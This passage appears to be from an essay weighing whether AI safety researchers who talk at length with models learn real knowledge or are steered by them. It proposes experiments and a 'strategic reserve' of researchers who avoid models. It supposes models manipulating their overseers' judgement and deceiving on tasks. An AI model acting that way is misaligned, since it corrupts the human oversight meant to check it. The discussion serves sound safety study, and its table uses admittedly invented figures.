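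He could also be right about today's models but wrong about later ones. One commenter expected models to change greatly as they develop, and compared current ones to a primitive brain before evolution added the prefrontal cortex. Conversations with Opus 4.5 can't show how a very different successor will behave.

Another commenter gave an explanation that doesn't depend on the models having manipulated anyone. People often grow attached to whatever they study, the commenter argued, so economists tend to play down the horrors of capitalism, and war enthusiasts the horrors of war. These people still usually understand their subject far better than outsiders do. A different commenter suspected that some people trust anyone who seems nice, so the longer they talk to Claude, the harder they find it to imagine that it would ever betray them.

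Some commenters argued that close contact with models produces real knowledge. One said that people who constantly experiment with models have original ideas they could not have had otherwise. Another asked for results that outsiders could judge, such as better software or art. This is a fair request, though someone could be very good at getting useful work out of a model and still misjudge whether it is safe.

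### Telling learning from steering

A researcher who becomes more optimistic about AI after 1,000 hours of conversation with it may have learned something or been steered. Vendrov raises both possibilities, and either would explain the change. To tell which happened, researchers need to know how often such conversations would produce the same optimism about a model that didn't deserve it.

Suppose researchers judge a set of models, half of which later prove reliable in tests the researchers haven't seen. The table gives invented figures for the share of models they call trustworthy and the chance that such a model is reliable.

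| | Reliable models they trust | Unreliable models they trust | Chance that a trusted model is reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before long use of AI | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| After long use, if they only learned | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| After long use, if they were only steered | 80% | 60% | 57% |
| After long use, if both happened | 90% | 50% | 64% |

The researchers judge the reliable models better in all three cases, but the cases differ in how they judge the unreliable ones. The last row fits the comment about economists and war enthusiasts, because these researchers' approval is slightly more informative than before, yet they trust half of the unreliable models.

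Dalrymple's claim about needing only two hours would be worth testing this way. Experienced users could spend two hours with each of several new models, then write down predictions of how each would behave in situations they had not seen. Newcomers could do the same, and a third group could make predictions from published test results alone. If the experienced users predicted most accurately, their impressions would be useful even if they could not explain them. Dalrymple does not simply approve of every model he talks to. He thinks OpenAI's o3, for example, ended up further from robust alignment than Opus 4.5.

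Another test would adapt Dalrymple's method of giving one version of a model different instructions and comparing its answers. Researchers could be randomly assigned to long conversations with a model that had been secretly instructed to be either optimistic or pessimistic about alignment. Afterwards, they would all judge how safe the same model is when it has neither instruction. Since both groups would be judging the same model, any difference between them beyond chance would come from the conversations.

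Some of the disagreement can be tested without human participants. If hostile instructions cause much of the deception, models should deceive less on the same tasks with friendlier instructions. Alfour would also give weight to the impressions of someone who had put models in many realistic moral situations and recorded how they acted.

Dalrymple predicts that much of the confusion about morality will have cleared up by 2032. This prediction is a weaker test, because people might also come to agree if conversations with the models had persuaded them all of the same thing.

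These tests can't establish how a model would behave with far more power than it has been given so far. One commenter expected no conclusive evidence either way, in which case alignment researchers' work would still be needed. Vendrov has since recorded further conversations about "emergent wisdom" in language models with Dalrymple, Alfour and Richard Ngo.

### Researchers who don't talk to models

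Vendrov proposes a "strategic reserve" of AI safety researchers who do not talk to models. Dalrymple also thinks some people should refuse to engage with models, in case the models' ideas have compromised everyone else's judgement.

One commenter thought the reserve should be a meaningful share of researchers, not one or two people. They added that avoiding conversations with AI might not be enough, because researchers also read the conversations that others choose to publish. Someone who never opens a chatbot could still absorb its ideas from the most enthusiastic users.

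The proposal may matter most inside AI companies. One commenter worried that employees who talk to their company's model all day also hear its ideas repeated by colleagues they trust. If ten colleagues agreed that the model is safe, their agreement would then be weaker evidence than it seems, as with the ten studies that all relied on one assumption.

It would be hard to tell from a reserve who is right, though. If its members stayed worried while everyone else relaxed, they might have escaped the models' influence or merely missed what the others had learned. The volunteers would probably have distrusted AI from the start. They would also still have to assess research that AI had helped produce, and Bowkis and colleagues warn that reviewers may miss the errors in such work.

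Members of a reserve could be more useful as judges than as a comparison group. They could decide in advance which results would count for or against a model's safety, while colleagues who know the model well suggest where to look for problems. Researchers who can't give up AI could do some of this by writing down, before they first talk to a new model, what would convince them it was unsafe.
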